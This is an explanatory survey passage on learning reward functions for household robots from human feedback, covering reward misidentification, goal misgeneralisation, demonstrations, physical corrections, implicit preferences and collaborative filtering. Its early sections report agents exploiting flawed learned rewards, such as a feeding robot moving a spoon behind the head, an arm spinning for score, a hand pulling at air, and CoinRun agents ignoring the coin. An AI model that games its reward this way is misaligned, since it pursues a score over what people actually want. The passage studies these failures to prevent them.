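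The feeding agent learned the wrong proxy because the spoon approached from the front in most recordings. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from front to back, negative in front of the mouth, zero at it and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, so along this line it contains the term −|d|. In front of the mouth, −|d| equals d, so a reward model that adds d instead fits those recordings perfectly. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the true term is −10 but the learned one is +10, which is higher than the 0 for a spoon at the mouth. The agent therefore moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

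In the reaching task, the agent learned to fold the arm up and spin it. Fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with good results in the recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight made little difference when the model ranked the recordings, but the agent could spin the arm much faster than anything in them, so speed added a lot to the score. As a result, the model scored a spinning folded arm above a successful reach, even though it had correctly ranked a folded arm below one in the recordings.

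### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, starting with *distractor features*, which are inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds in reaching. Removing them improved reaching drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Feeding didn't benefit, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward and so can't be removed. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also finds that distractors mislead reward models, and reduces the problem by using people's reasons for their choices as well as the choices themselves.

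They also simulated four imperfect labellers. One chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, one gave less weight to the earlier parts of a recording, one skipped any pair in which both recordings were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance fell sharply. One reward model with an accuracy of 0.995 on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had an accuracy of 0.985. In the reaching task, the Bradley–Terry labeller got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, but extra comparisons from it seemed to make the agent worse.

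The labeller that skipped bad pairs is the most instructive for a household, because its answers can all be correct while it withholds information about which kinds of failure are worse. An owner who doesn't bother to compare two filthy rooms does the same.

Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model did the most damage. When the model's inputs included the position of the food, the feeding agent succeeded in 97% of attempts (this version worked much better than the one in the table). Without that input, it succeeded in 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward, also without the food's position, succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the task was possible without that information. The reward model failed because it had to explain preferences about food using other features, and it put weight on a joint angle and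 on movements unrelated to the preferences. A robot that cannot detect smells would have a similar problem learning the preferences of an owner who dislikes the smell of bleach.

Scratching failed for a different reason. A proper scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved at least a certain distance since its last contact, and not to press too hard. The reward model had all this information but did not learn to combine it, even when the researchers gave it more data, a larger network and perfect labels, and removed the distractors. Performance rose sharply only when they added a ready-made feature recording whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the model picks up simple correlations that hold throughout a recording, and so misses rules in which each variable matters only in a certain context. Personal standards often depend on context in this way. For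 example, toys on the floor may be fine while the children are playing but a mess once they are in bed.

### Why more data or a bigger model may not help

The 52,326 comparisons are far more than any owner will make, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause of these failures. As the table shows, extra data helped feeding a good deal but did very little for the other two tasks. More recordings of a spoon approaching from the front do not show what is wrong with a spoon behind the head. Extra data did fix the reward model in another task, making a simulated animal run, but the true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model could observe directly.

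Larger networks were no more reliable, helping consistently only in the feeding task and only with the largest dataset. In one comparison, the reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's in the recorded situations (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent), but farther from it in the situations the agent went on to visit (0.707 against 0.598).

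To keep the agent in familiar situations, Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish recorded situations from the ones agents visit, and subtracted points when a situation looked unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance even got worse, apparently because the agent could exploit the second network's errors as well. That network did not change while the agent trained, so a penalty that adapts might work better.

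*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to distrust accuracy figures. It compares a reward model's average error on test data with *regret*, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible. A sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic distributions of data under which regret can still be high. In the rug example, an error rate of 0.1% was too high because the robot would seek out the rooms in that 0.1%. Similar problems remain when designers keep the agent close to its original behaviour, as is common in training language models.

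Which proxy a model learns can also depend on chance. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with deliberate confounds. "Offline" means that all the comparisons concern behaviour recorded in advance. In three of the worlds, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. But the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other worlds, the goal is usually in the same place or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

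Chen and colleagues ran each method five times from different random starting points. In the world with lava to avoid, the standard method averaged 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, largely because some runs learned the spurious goal and others didn't. Two identical robots with the same owner could presumably learn different meanings of "clean" in the same way. The researchers' own method selects the recordings whose labels should reduce the model's uncertainty most, and sorts them all into a single ranking. It averaged 17.7 in the lava world with a standard deviation of 2.0, and did best in five of the six worlds. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because each method had only five runs and the labels were nearly error-free.

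### Harder search finds bigger errors

Tien and colleagues used synthetic labels. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested whether a careful human would do better, using a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The arm had already learned the task from demonstrations and succeeded in 10 runs out of 10. One author then compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. These judgements agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the author could decide, and the reward model trained on them was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons.

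The robot used the model to choose among 256 variations on the behaviour it already knew. The drawer opened in all 20 runs of a gentle search, which blended many of the variations, but in no runs of a hard search, which closely followed the highest-scoring ones. In the hard search, the hand pulled at the air about ten centimetres short of the handle.

The author had been unable to tell the two clips apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers labelled all 300 with the true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 runs out of 10. This fell to zero when they left out the 55 difficult pairs, but did not change when they left out 55 pairs at random. A planner often compares variations that are nearly alike, so it depends on fine distinctions that the person could not make. Another of the researchers' reward models, fitted to 500 synthetic labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but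 its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with the true ones.

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much harder search can magnify an error. Suppose the planner has N candidates and the reward model's errors across them have a standard deviation of σ. If the planner averages over the k candidates with the highest scores, the improvement the model predicts can exceed the true improvement by at most

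σ × √(N/k − 1)

With 256 candidates, averaging over the best 64 limits the overestimate to about 1.7σ, while taking the single best allows almost 16σ. These are worst-case limits, and search was not always harmful. On a window-opening task, it helped with every number of labels tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, but not on a plate-sliding task.

Spending half of a 500-comparison budget on the planner's own attempts helped most. That fits the lesson from Pong. But Tien and colleagues had tried something similar, adding comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, and their agents still performed poorly. So fresh comparisons can help, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them alone.

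Optimisation can make both the intended behaviour and the wrong behaviour more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores images of a robot at work. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings stayed about the same. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

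Before training, most of the robot's failures were fumbles that achieved nothing and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher, so training turned fumbles into wrong-drawer openings as well as successes. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but about five in six of those failures were fumbles, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, the figure was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A designer who checked only the overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the problem.

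### Reward models that have seen too few failures

Developers now train reward models such as Robometer once for many tasks, instead of fitting one to each user's comparisons. A household robot might well start from such a model, and it would then inherit the model's errors. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, argue that these models score behaviour too highly because developers train them mostly on successes. Failures on real robots are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers often discard the ones they have.

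They compared three reward models with human evaluators who had scored videos of real robots. When the task was picking something up and putting it down, the models ordered pairs of attempts as the evaluators did 72% to 77% of the time. When the robot used a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video from their own laboratory, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled beside the plate while the scores from two of the models kept rising.

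Tian and colleagues then showed one of the models examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures barely improved accuracy. Adding videos of real failures improved it by about 8% on simple tasks, where the mistakes were easy to see. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the videos came with a score for every moment, marking where things went wrong.

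Tian and colleagues argue that the models do not need to feel a bad grip to recognise it, since people judge these behaviours accurately without touch or force readings. They also argue that having the model estimate its own uncertainty cannot replace examples of failure, which are expensive to collect, because without them nobody can work out how often the model mistakes a failure for a success. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment is narrower than the conclusion. It used examples of failure from the same tasks as the test, and the researchers did not train a robot on the improved scores. The drawer results also suggest that the choice of failures matters more than their number, because the many fumbles there only made Robometer look better than it was.

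*RoboReward* (2026) describes much the same weakness in a leading robotics model, which gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to select among them. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than the state of the task, and none of them signalled when the camera angle hid the decisive part of the scene, such as a stain under a rug.

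### Wrong goals from a correct reward

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a model competently pursuing an unintended goal despite correct feedback throughout training. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

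An agent can also learn the wrong proxy from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of simple arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" In all ten examples, it had been right to ask at least one question before answering.

Confounded features cause both reward misidentification, where the learned reward function is wrong, and goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns the wrong behaviour from a correct reward function. To tell which has happened, one can check how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. In the feeding task, the learned function gave a high score to a spoon behind the head, so a better trained agent would only have put the spoon there more reliably. In CoinRun, running past the coin earned no reward,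 and varying the coin's position during training made this failure rarer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can also occur together. A cleaning robot might wrongly learn from its owner's judgements that only visible dirt counts. If all the visible dirt during its training happened to be in the kitchen, it might then learn to mop the kitchen and leave the hall alone.

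## What can a person tell the agent besides a verdict?

A robot that has only been told "clean" or "messy" can wrongly infer that its owner judges rooms by visible dirt, and more verdicts on similar rooms will not correct it. The owner can also mop while the robot watches, push its arm away from a vase, point out which rooms seem alike to her, or explain what was wrong. These kinds of feedback differ in what they reveal and what they require of her.

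Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them into one framework by treating each as a choice the person made. To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know what else she could have done, and which behaviour of the robot each option stands for. If she switches it off halfway across a rug, her alternative was to leave it running, so she probably thought that stopping there was better than the rest of its plan. The probability that she chooses an option c is

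P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all the options c′)

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A choice from many options can reveal more than a choice from two. Suppose the robot has to infer whether a dry floor is worth one point to the owner or nothing, and β is 1. If she chooses between two options and picks the only one with a dry floor, the odds of "one point" rise by a factor of about 1.5. With ten options, the factor is about 2.3. A demonstration is a choice from a very large set, because she could have shown the robot any course of action.

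Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must reach a goal by going round a rug or crossing it, perhaps dirtying it. The table shows what each kind of feedback rules out if the person always chooses the best option.

| Feedback | Options the person had | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes that both reach the goal | The two routes | That walking on the rug is good |
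| Demonstrating a route | Every possible route | That walking on the rug is good, that dirtying it is good, that reaching the goal is bad |
| Pushing the robot off the rug | Every other push | About as much as the demonstration, but nothing about the goal |
| Saying "avoid the rug" | Every other instruction | About as much as the push |
| Having left the rug untrodden | Every other state of the room | About as much as the push |

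The advantage of a demonstration depends on the robot knowing what else the person could have done. If the owner mops with cold water because the boiler is broken, a robot that thinks she had hot water will conclude that she prefers cold. She also has to be able to do the chore, and she may have bought the robot because she can't. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback to ask for at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments.

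The framework also changes how a robot should interpret plain praise and blame. People tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, so "bad" means "worse than I expected" rather than a low score on a fixed scale. An owner who expects little of her robot may call a room clean when she would have called the same room messy if a professional had cleaned it.

### Pushing the robot

A physical correction usually takes less work than a full demonstration, because the person steps in only where the robot goes wrong. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned route as soon as the person lets go. The robot arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) learns from the push instead. It estimates the route the person intended, compares it with its own, and changes the weights of the features on which the two differ. It then replans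 the rest of the task.

Ten people pushed a robot arm to correct it when it carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it treated them as disturbances. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9).

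Pushes can mislead too. Someone who pulls the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and the robot may take the tilt as a preference. Losey and colleagues tried having the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In a simulation, a clumsy person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body corrected this robot for 3.56 time steps on average, against 5.24 for one that updated every weight. With real people, the restriction helped when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, but when only the height was wrong, updating every weight gave a better estimate of how much height mattered. In both studies the researchers chose the objective and told it to the participants, so the results show how well people can convey a standard they already have clearly in mind.

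### Showing which features matter

Verdicts, demonstrations and pushes all leave the robot to work out which features the person is attending to. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) infer these features by showing a person three recordings of a robot's behaviour and asking which two are most similar. In a home, an owner might group a muddy pale carpet with dark tiles covered in crumbs, and leave out spotless dark tiles. Her answer suggests that dirt matters to her and the colour of the floor doesn't, but it doesn't show whether she likes dirt.

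A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for the two similar recordings together. If A and B are the similar pair and C is the odd one out, the training loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

plus the same expression with A and B exchanged. Here d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero when C is farther from both A and B than they are from each other, by at least the margin. The robot then learns what a particular person likes from ordinary comparisons, using these lists in place of raw sensor data.

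In a simulated arm task where each recording contained 2,037 numbers, 100 answers were too few to help, but with 1,000 the method beat every alternative. One alternative, a network trained on the same number of preference judgements, often did worse than a network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences.

They then collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten people and pooled them. The resulting network captured the true features twice as well as a random one, and it also helped predict the preferences of people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of the pool. But this second gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants misjudged the recordings because they saw a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen. Others struggled when two features changed at once. An owner might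 have the same trouble deciding whether a muddy room is more like a cluttered room or like one that is both muddy and cluttered. The researchers had also told everyone which two features to consider. A thousand such questions are far too many for one household, so the method makes sense mainly when many people share the work.

A more direct approach is to ask the person which features mattered, as Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) do in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. After choosing between two options, the person compares them feature by feature and describes what decided the choice. The robot treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, much as a listener would.

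This lets the robot get several comparisons from one answer. Suppose the owner prefers a room with a clean floor, straight cushions and an open window to one with a dirty floor, crooked cushions and a closed window, and says she chose it for the floor. The robot can swap the cushions between the two rooms, or the windows, or both, and assume she would still choose the room with the clean floor. Her answer then gives four comparisons, or 2^k if the rooms differ in k features she didn't mention. In simulated choices between mushrooms with six features, the full method learned faster than comparisons alone, especially when only one feature mattered.

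Peng and colleagues also measured the effort involved, with 36 people in three groups of 12. People who compared both the mushrooms and every feature found the task harder, slower and more frustrating than people who compared only the mushrooms. A third group did all of that and also described what mattered, yet showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. This is odd, since the third group had the most to do, and with only 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a real difference.

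The participants scored mushrooms by rules the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features counted. An owner may leave a feature out, mentioning only the floor when the closed window bothered her too. The robot will then assume that she would choose a clean floor with a closed window over a dirty floor with an open one, though she never said so and may not believe it. As a precaution, the method treats a feature as irrelevant only for the values in that comparison.

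### Giving reasons in ordinary language

Asking about features works only if somebody has listed them beforehand. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead lets people give a reason in a sentence. In its example, a robot arm must pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model that scores redness therefore makes no mistakes in training, but it may pick the small box when it later has to choose between a large blue one and a small red one. If the person had added "because it picks up the large box", the robot would have had evidence that size was what mattered.

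The method, ReCouPLe, represents recordings and sentences as vectors, which are lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows. A trainable network turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a vector φ. A fixed language model turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ·θ, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

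φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

where ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ. The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ, which the reason explains, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which it doesn't.

To see why this helps, suppose that ψ is (1, 0), θ is (1, 1), and the first entry of φ records size and the second redness. An ordinary reward model might represent a large red box as (2, 3) and a small blue one as (1, 0). Their scores are 5 and 1, so the model ranks them correctly. With the colours swapped, the large blue box is (2, 0) and scores 2, while the small red one is (1, 3) and scores 4, so the model ranks them incorrectly. If training had removed the difference in the second entry, the large box would have scored higher both times.

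ReCouPLe does this with three terms in its training loss:

- The *reason loss* applies the Bradley–Terry model to r∥ alone, so the part along the reason has to account for the person's choice.
- The *consistency loss* keeps the rest of the reward from accounting for the choice as well. The strict version is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which is zero when recordings A and B score the same apart from the reason. A looser version only pushes r∥ to separate the recordings more than r⊥ does, and adds the ordinary comparison loss on the whole reward.
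- The *ratio term* penalises the network if r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the reward, so that it does not squeeze everything into the direction of the reason.

These terms alone cannot guarantee that the network puts size rather than colour along the direction of the reason, because either would fit if the large box were always red. The experiments dealt with this by training on several tasks together. In a simulator with two cubes, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin or push it. The reason was always "the cube is larger", and only size fits it in all the tasks.

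The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model gave the higher score to the recording with the larger cube. These are the results for picking, where "state" means that the model received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers:

| Training | Accuracy from state | Accuracy from images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 0.540 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons only, two tasks | 0.600 | 0.167 |
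| Two tasks, with reasons as an extra training signal but no split | 0.620 | 0.290 |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe (strict version) | 0.820 | 0.707 |

An accuracy of 0.167 is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was mostly scoring colour. ReCouPLe still reached 0.783 from state when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, so an owner might not have to explain every choice. Agents trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also completed the colour-swapped tasks more often than those trained on the alternatives, which matters because an accurate reward model can still mislead an agent.

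Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy on the two colour-swapped tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, and removing the ratio term as well made almost no further difference. The strict version assumes that the stated reason is the only relevant difference between the two recordings, which was true of the cubes by design. The looser version reached only 0.633 on picking from state. But in a second simulator, where background colour was the confounded feature and the reasons varied, the looser version did better, scoring 0.793 on a pushing task against 0.713 for the strict one and 0.233 for comparisons alone. Real rooms usually differ in many ways at once, so a home is probably more like the second simulator.

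In these tests, a program supplied the labels and reasons instead of people. With the cubes, every reason was true and complete, but in the second simulator the program sometimes cited a secondary factor, as a person might. Real people's reasons can be worse. An owner may say "because the floor is clean" when the smell of bleach also influenced her, or blame the dirt when it was the clutter that annoyed her. The strict loss would then train the robot to disregard the smell or the clutter, a mistake that a bare verdict would not have encouraged. People often cannot state the rules they judge by, so incomplete reasons are likely to be common.

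### What a home shows before anyone speaks

Owners also reveal preferences without trying to. A neat row of shoes by the front door, for example, shows that somebody arranged them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a way for a robot to learn from such evidence when it first arrives.

In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still unbroken. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), an article on the website Robohub, applies the same reasoning to a clean floor, since somebody indifferent to dirt would at some point have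 walked across it in dirty shoes. The evidence comes from people's effort, so the robot can learn little from a dusty vase, because dust gathers whether or not anyone wants it to.

To turn this into an inference, the robot asks how probable the room's present state, s₀, would be under each possible set of reward weights θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

A "past" is a complete sequence of things Alice might have done before the robot arrived. The method simulates how she would have behaved under different weights and looks for the weights that make the observed room most probable.

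Suppose an owner who doesn't care about dirt has a 20% chance each day of leaving some on the floor and never removes it, while an owner who does care has a clean floor 95% of the time. After ten days, the first owner's floor is still clean with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a robot initially thought the two kinds of owner equally likely, finding a clean floor would make it about 90% sure that its owner cares. If she had moved in only the day before, it would be 54% sure. And if the landlord had the floor cleaned that morning, the robot would learn nothing about her from seeing it clean.

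Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. The robot knew the effects of every action, and the researchers had listed the features. A robot that followed only its instruction walked over the vase and broke it. The robot that also inferred Alice's preferences learned a penalty for broken vases and walked around the vase. It also learned a small reward for carpets, but only because the routes Alice could have taken usually crossed them.

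The researchers then moved the vase away from any route Alice would have taken. When the robot knew where she had started, it broke the vase, because the unbroken vase was no longer evidence that she cared about it. When the robot considered every possible starting point, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes would have gone through it.

The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been there. In another gridworld, it found two apples in a basket and correctly inferred that it should pick more. But if it had assumed she had been there for 100 time steps, in which she could have picked many more than two, it would have concluded that she cared little about apples. Overestimating the time had less effect on what the robot learned to avoid, such as breaking vases.

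Confounded features are a problem here too. In one room, a toy train was running and a battery was missing. The method inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the state of the room.

Mess is harder to interpret than cleanliness. As Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess reveals little about how clean they want it to be. What a robot infers from mess can also conflict with its instructions, because it will infer no wish for cleanliness from a messy room even if the owner has just asked it to clean. In the gridworlds, the robot added the inferred reward to the instructed one, but Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer it to notice the conflict and ask the owner.

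Lindner and colleagues extended the method to simulated bodies that move continuously, where a computer cannot list every possible past. They trained neural networks to simulate backwards in time from the present. Given a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on one leg, the method learned to reproduce the balancing fairly well. But when the task was running backwards, the full method scored 5,730 on average, against 12,443 for an agent rewarded only for staying similar to the snapshot and 13,361 for one trained on the true reward. The networks were also hard to train.

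Both versions assume that one person shaped the environment. In a shared home, one person may keep the floor clean while another drops coats on the chairs. A robot that attributes both habits to its owner will infer a standard that nobody in the house holds.

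## What can other people's preferences contribute?

When an owner has given only a few judgements, her robot's conclusions depend largely on its prior. The robot in the earlier examples started with equal probabilities, but it could start from what other people want. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people care only about objects being in place, 30% only about the floor and 10% about both. A new owner, who makes no mistakes, says a room is messy when its objects are in place but its floor is dirty, so she can't belong to the 60%. By Bayes' rule, the two remaining groups keep their ratio of three to one, so the robot should be 75% sure that she cares only about floors and 25% sure that she cares about both. With equal priors, the same judgement left the two possibilities equally likely.

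If the owner misjudges one room in ten, there is a 64% chance that she cares only about the floor, a 21% chance that she cares about both the floor and the objects, and a 14% chance that she cares only about the objects. A robot with limited time would then mop and leave the clutter. That suits most owners who give this verdict, but it will annoy those who care about both, until they judge an untidy room with a spotless floor.

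The survey doesn't help an owner who cares only about smell. If the dirty room also smelled of the kitchen bin, her verdict would still make the robot 75% sure that she cares about floors. If she later calls a tidy, spotless room messy because the bin is full, the robot treats this as a mistake, because her standard has a prior of zero. If one person in a thousand in the survey had shared her standard, the robot could learn it, but would need four such verdicts to be 87% sure. If 30% had shared it, one verdict would make the robot 79% sure.

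### Predicting shelves from strangers' answers

Shopping and film websites have long made predictions of this kind with *collaborative filtering*, which uses the known tastes of many people to fill in the unknown tastes of one. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applied it to tidying. The researchers asked 1,284 people online whether they would put pairs of groceries, such as pasta and tomato sauce, on the same shelf, and recorded "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The answers went into a table with a row for each of 179 pairs and a column for each person. Each person rated about 30 pairs, so only about 16% of the table was filled in.

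To predict the missing entries, the method describes every pair and every person with a few numbers. The predicted rating of pair i by person j is

r = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j

Here μ is the average of all the ratings, b_i is how much higher or lower than average people rate this pair, and b_j is how much higher or lower this person rates pairs in general. The last term captures individual taste by multiplying three numbers that describe the pair (s_i) by the corresponding three that describe the person (t_j) and adding the results. A computer looks for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty on large values.

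Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in s and t in advance. In the fitted model, the pairs closest to pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes with maple syrup and cereal with honey, so the numbers probably reflect, among other things, whether people use two foods together. Suppose a single number records this, with a value of 0.5 for pasta and sauce, and people rate this pair 0.1 above the average rating in the data, which was about 0.375. Someone who shelves foods by use might have a t of 0.8, which gives a prediction of 0.875, close to "yes". Someone who keeps jars with jars might have a t of −0.8, which gives 0.075, close to "no". The robot can learn which kind of person its owner is from whether she keeps the maple syrup with the pancakes.

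For a new owner, the robot can keep the numbers for the pairs fixed and fit only the owner's four, b_j and the three in t_j. Fitting these four takes far fewer answers than asking for all 179 ratings. In tests, this worked as well as refitting the whole model once the database held at least 750 people who were representative of the new owner. A model with more numbers per person reproduced the known ratings better but predicted new ones worse, especially for people who had given few answers.

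Abdo and colleagues measured accuracy with the F-score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both false and missed answers. With 20 of a person's ratings, their method scored 0.63, while predicting the average rating for everybody scored 0.45. With only eight ratings, chosen to cover different kinds of pair, it still reached 0.6. Most of the gain came from people for whom the average wrongly predicted "maybe" instead of a definite answer, or a definite answer instead of "maybe". Both methods rarely predicted "yes" for a "no" or the reverse (about 2.5% of predictions).

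The robot must then use the ratings to assign objects to shelves, but ratings can conflict. A person may want pasta next to rice and pasta next to tomato sauce, but not rice next to tomato sauce. The method therefore groups the objects so that it separates as few well-matched pairs as possible. To test it, the researchers had 15 people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, then removed some groceries and predicted where they belonged. The method chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time with one object missing and 41% with ten missing. Using the average ratings instead gave error rates of 36% and 54%. But when more than 11 of the 17 objects were missing, the average did better, because too few objects remained to infer the person's preferences.

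The researchers also asked 15 other people to complete a stranger's shelves by looking at what was already there. These participants misplaced 7% of the objects when two were missing and 33% when ten were. They seem to have done somewhat better than the method, though each figure comes from only 15 attempts. In 25 trials on a real robot, which fetched two objects per trial, the method picked the right shelf for 82% of the objects.

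### Turning a tidied table into a short vector

Sorting objects by shelf doesn't specify exactly where they go. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduces NeatNet to predict these positions, learning from whole arrangements instead of ratings. One neural network, the encoder, receives the names and positions of all the objects in a scene that someone has tidied, and compresses them into a short list of numbers, the *user vector*. A second network receives that vector and the names of some objects, and predicts where this person would put them. The two networks train together on many people's scenes. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and real positions, plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of user vectors close to a bell curve centred on zero.

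The vector is too short to hold every position, so the encoder has to find habits that explain many positions at once. When the researchers plotted the vectors for a dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters, although the network had received no information about handedness. The network receives object names as *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. This lets NeatNet place a laptop it has not encountered before, using information about the user's computer and keyboard.

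The researchers collected scenes from 75 people with an online tidying simulator, trained on 67 of them and tested on the other eight. When they hid one object on a dining table and predicted its place, the errors were as follows:

| Object | Error of the average position | Error of NeatNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 15.06 cm | 1.18 cm |
| Knife | 13.48 cm | 1.44 cm |
| Cup | 11.42 cm | 5.72 cm |
| Plate | 1.64 cm | 1.96 cm |

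Different people put the fork on different sides, so the average position falls in between, where nobody wants a fork. Nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place, so the average was slightly better for the plate.

The eight testers also scored whole arrangements from 0 to 10. For scenes they had already tidied, they gave NeatNet's version 8.76 on average and their own version 8.51. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to random slips in people's own placements, which the network smooths out using what it has learned from others. Smoothing is reasonable for a crooked fork, but it could also undo an odd placement that someone chose on purpose. Much of the quality came from preferences that people share. On the dining table and office desk, a method that learned only what people generally find tidy scored 7.40, against about 9 for NeatNet.

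On a scene that NeatNet had not seen a given person tidy, it scored 9.65, while the best alternative scored 6.94. The test used coloured shapes that people lined up by either shape or colour, so one example was enough to tell which habit a person had. Learning how someone tidies a real kitchen would be harder.

### Reward models with a hidden user vector

NeatNet predicts positions, but the same design can predict rewards, so it can cover any task whose outcomes people can compare. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), in which an encoder turns a few of a person's comparisons into a vector z. The reward model then scores each outcome together with z, so r(A) in the Bradley–Terry model becomes r(A, z).

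For example, z could be a single number, 1 for people who care about dirt and −1 for people who care about clutter. A cluttered but clean room can then score high when z is 1 and low when z is −1.

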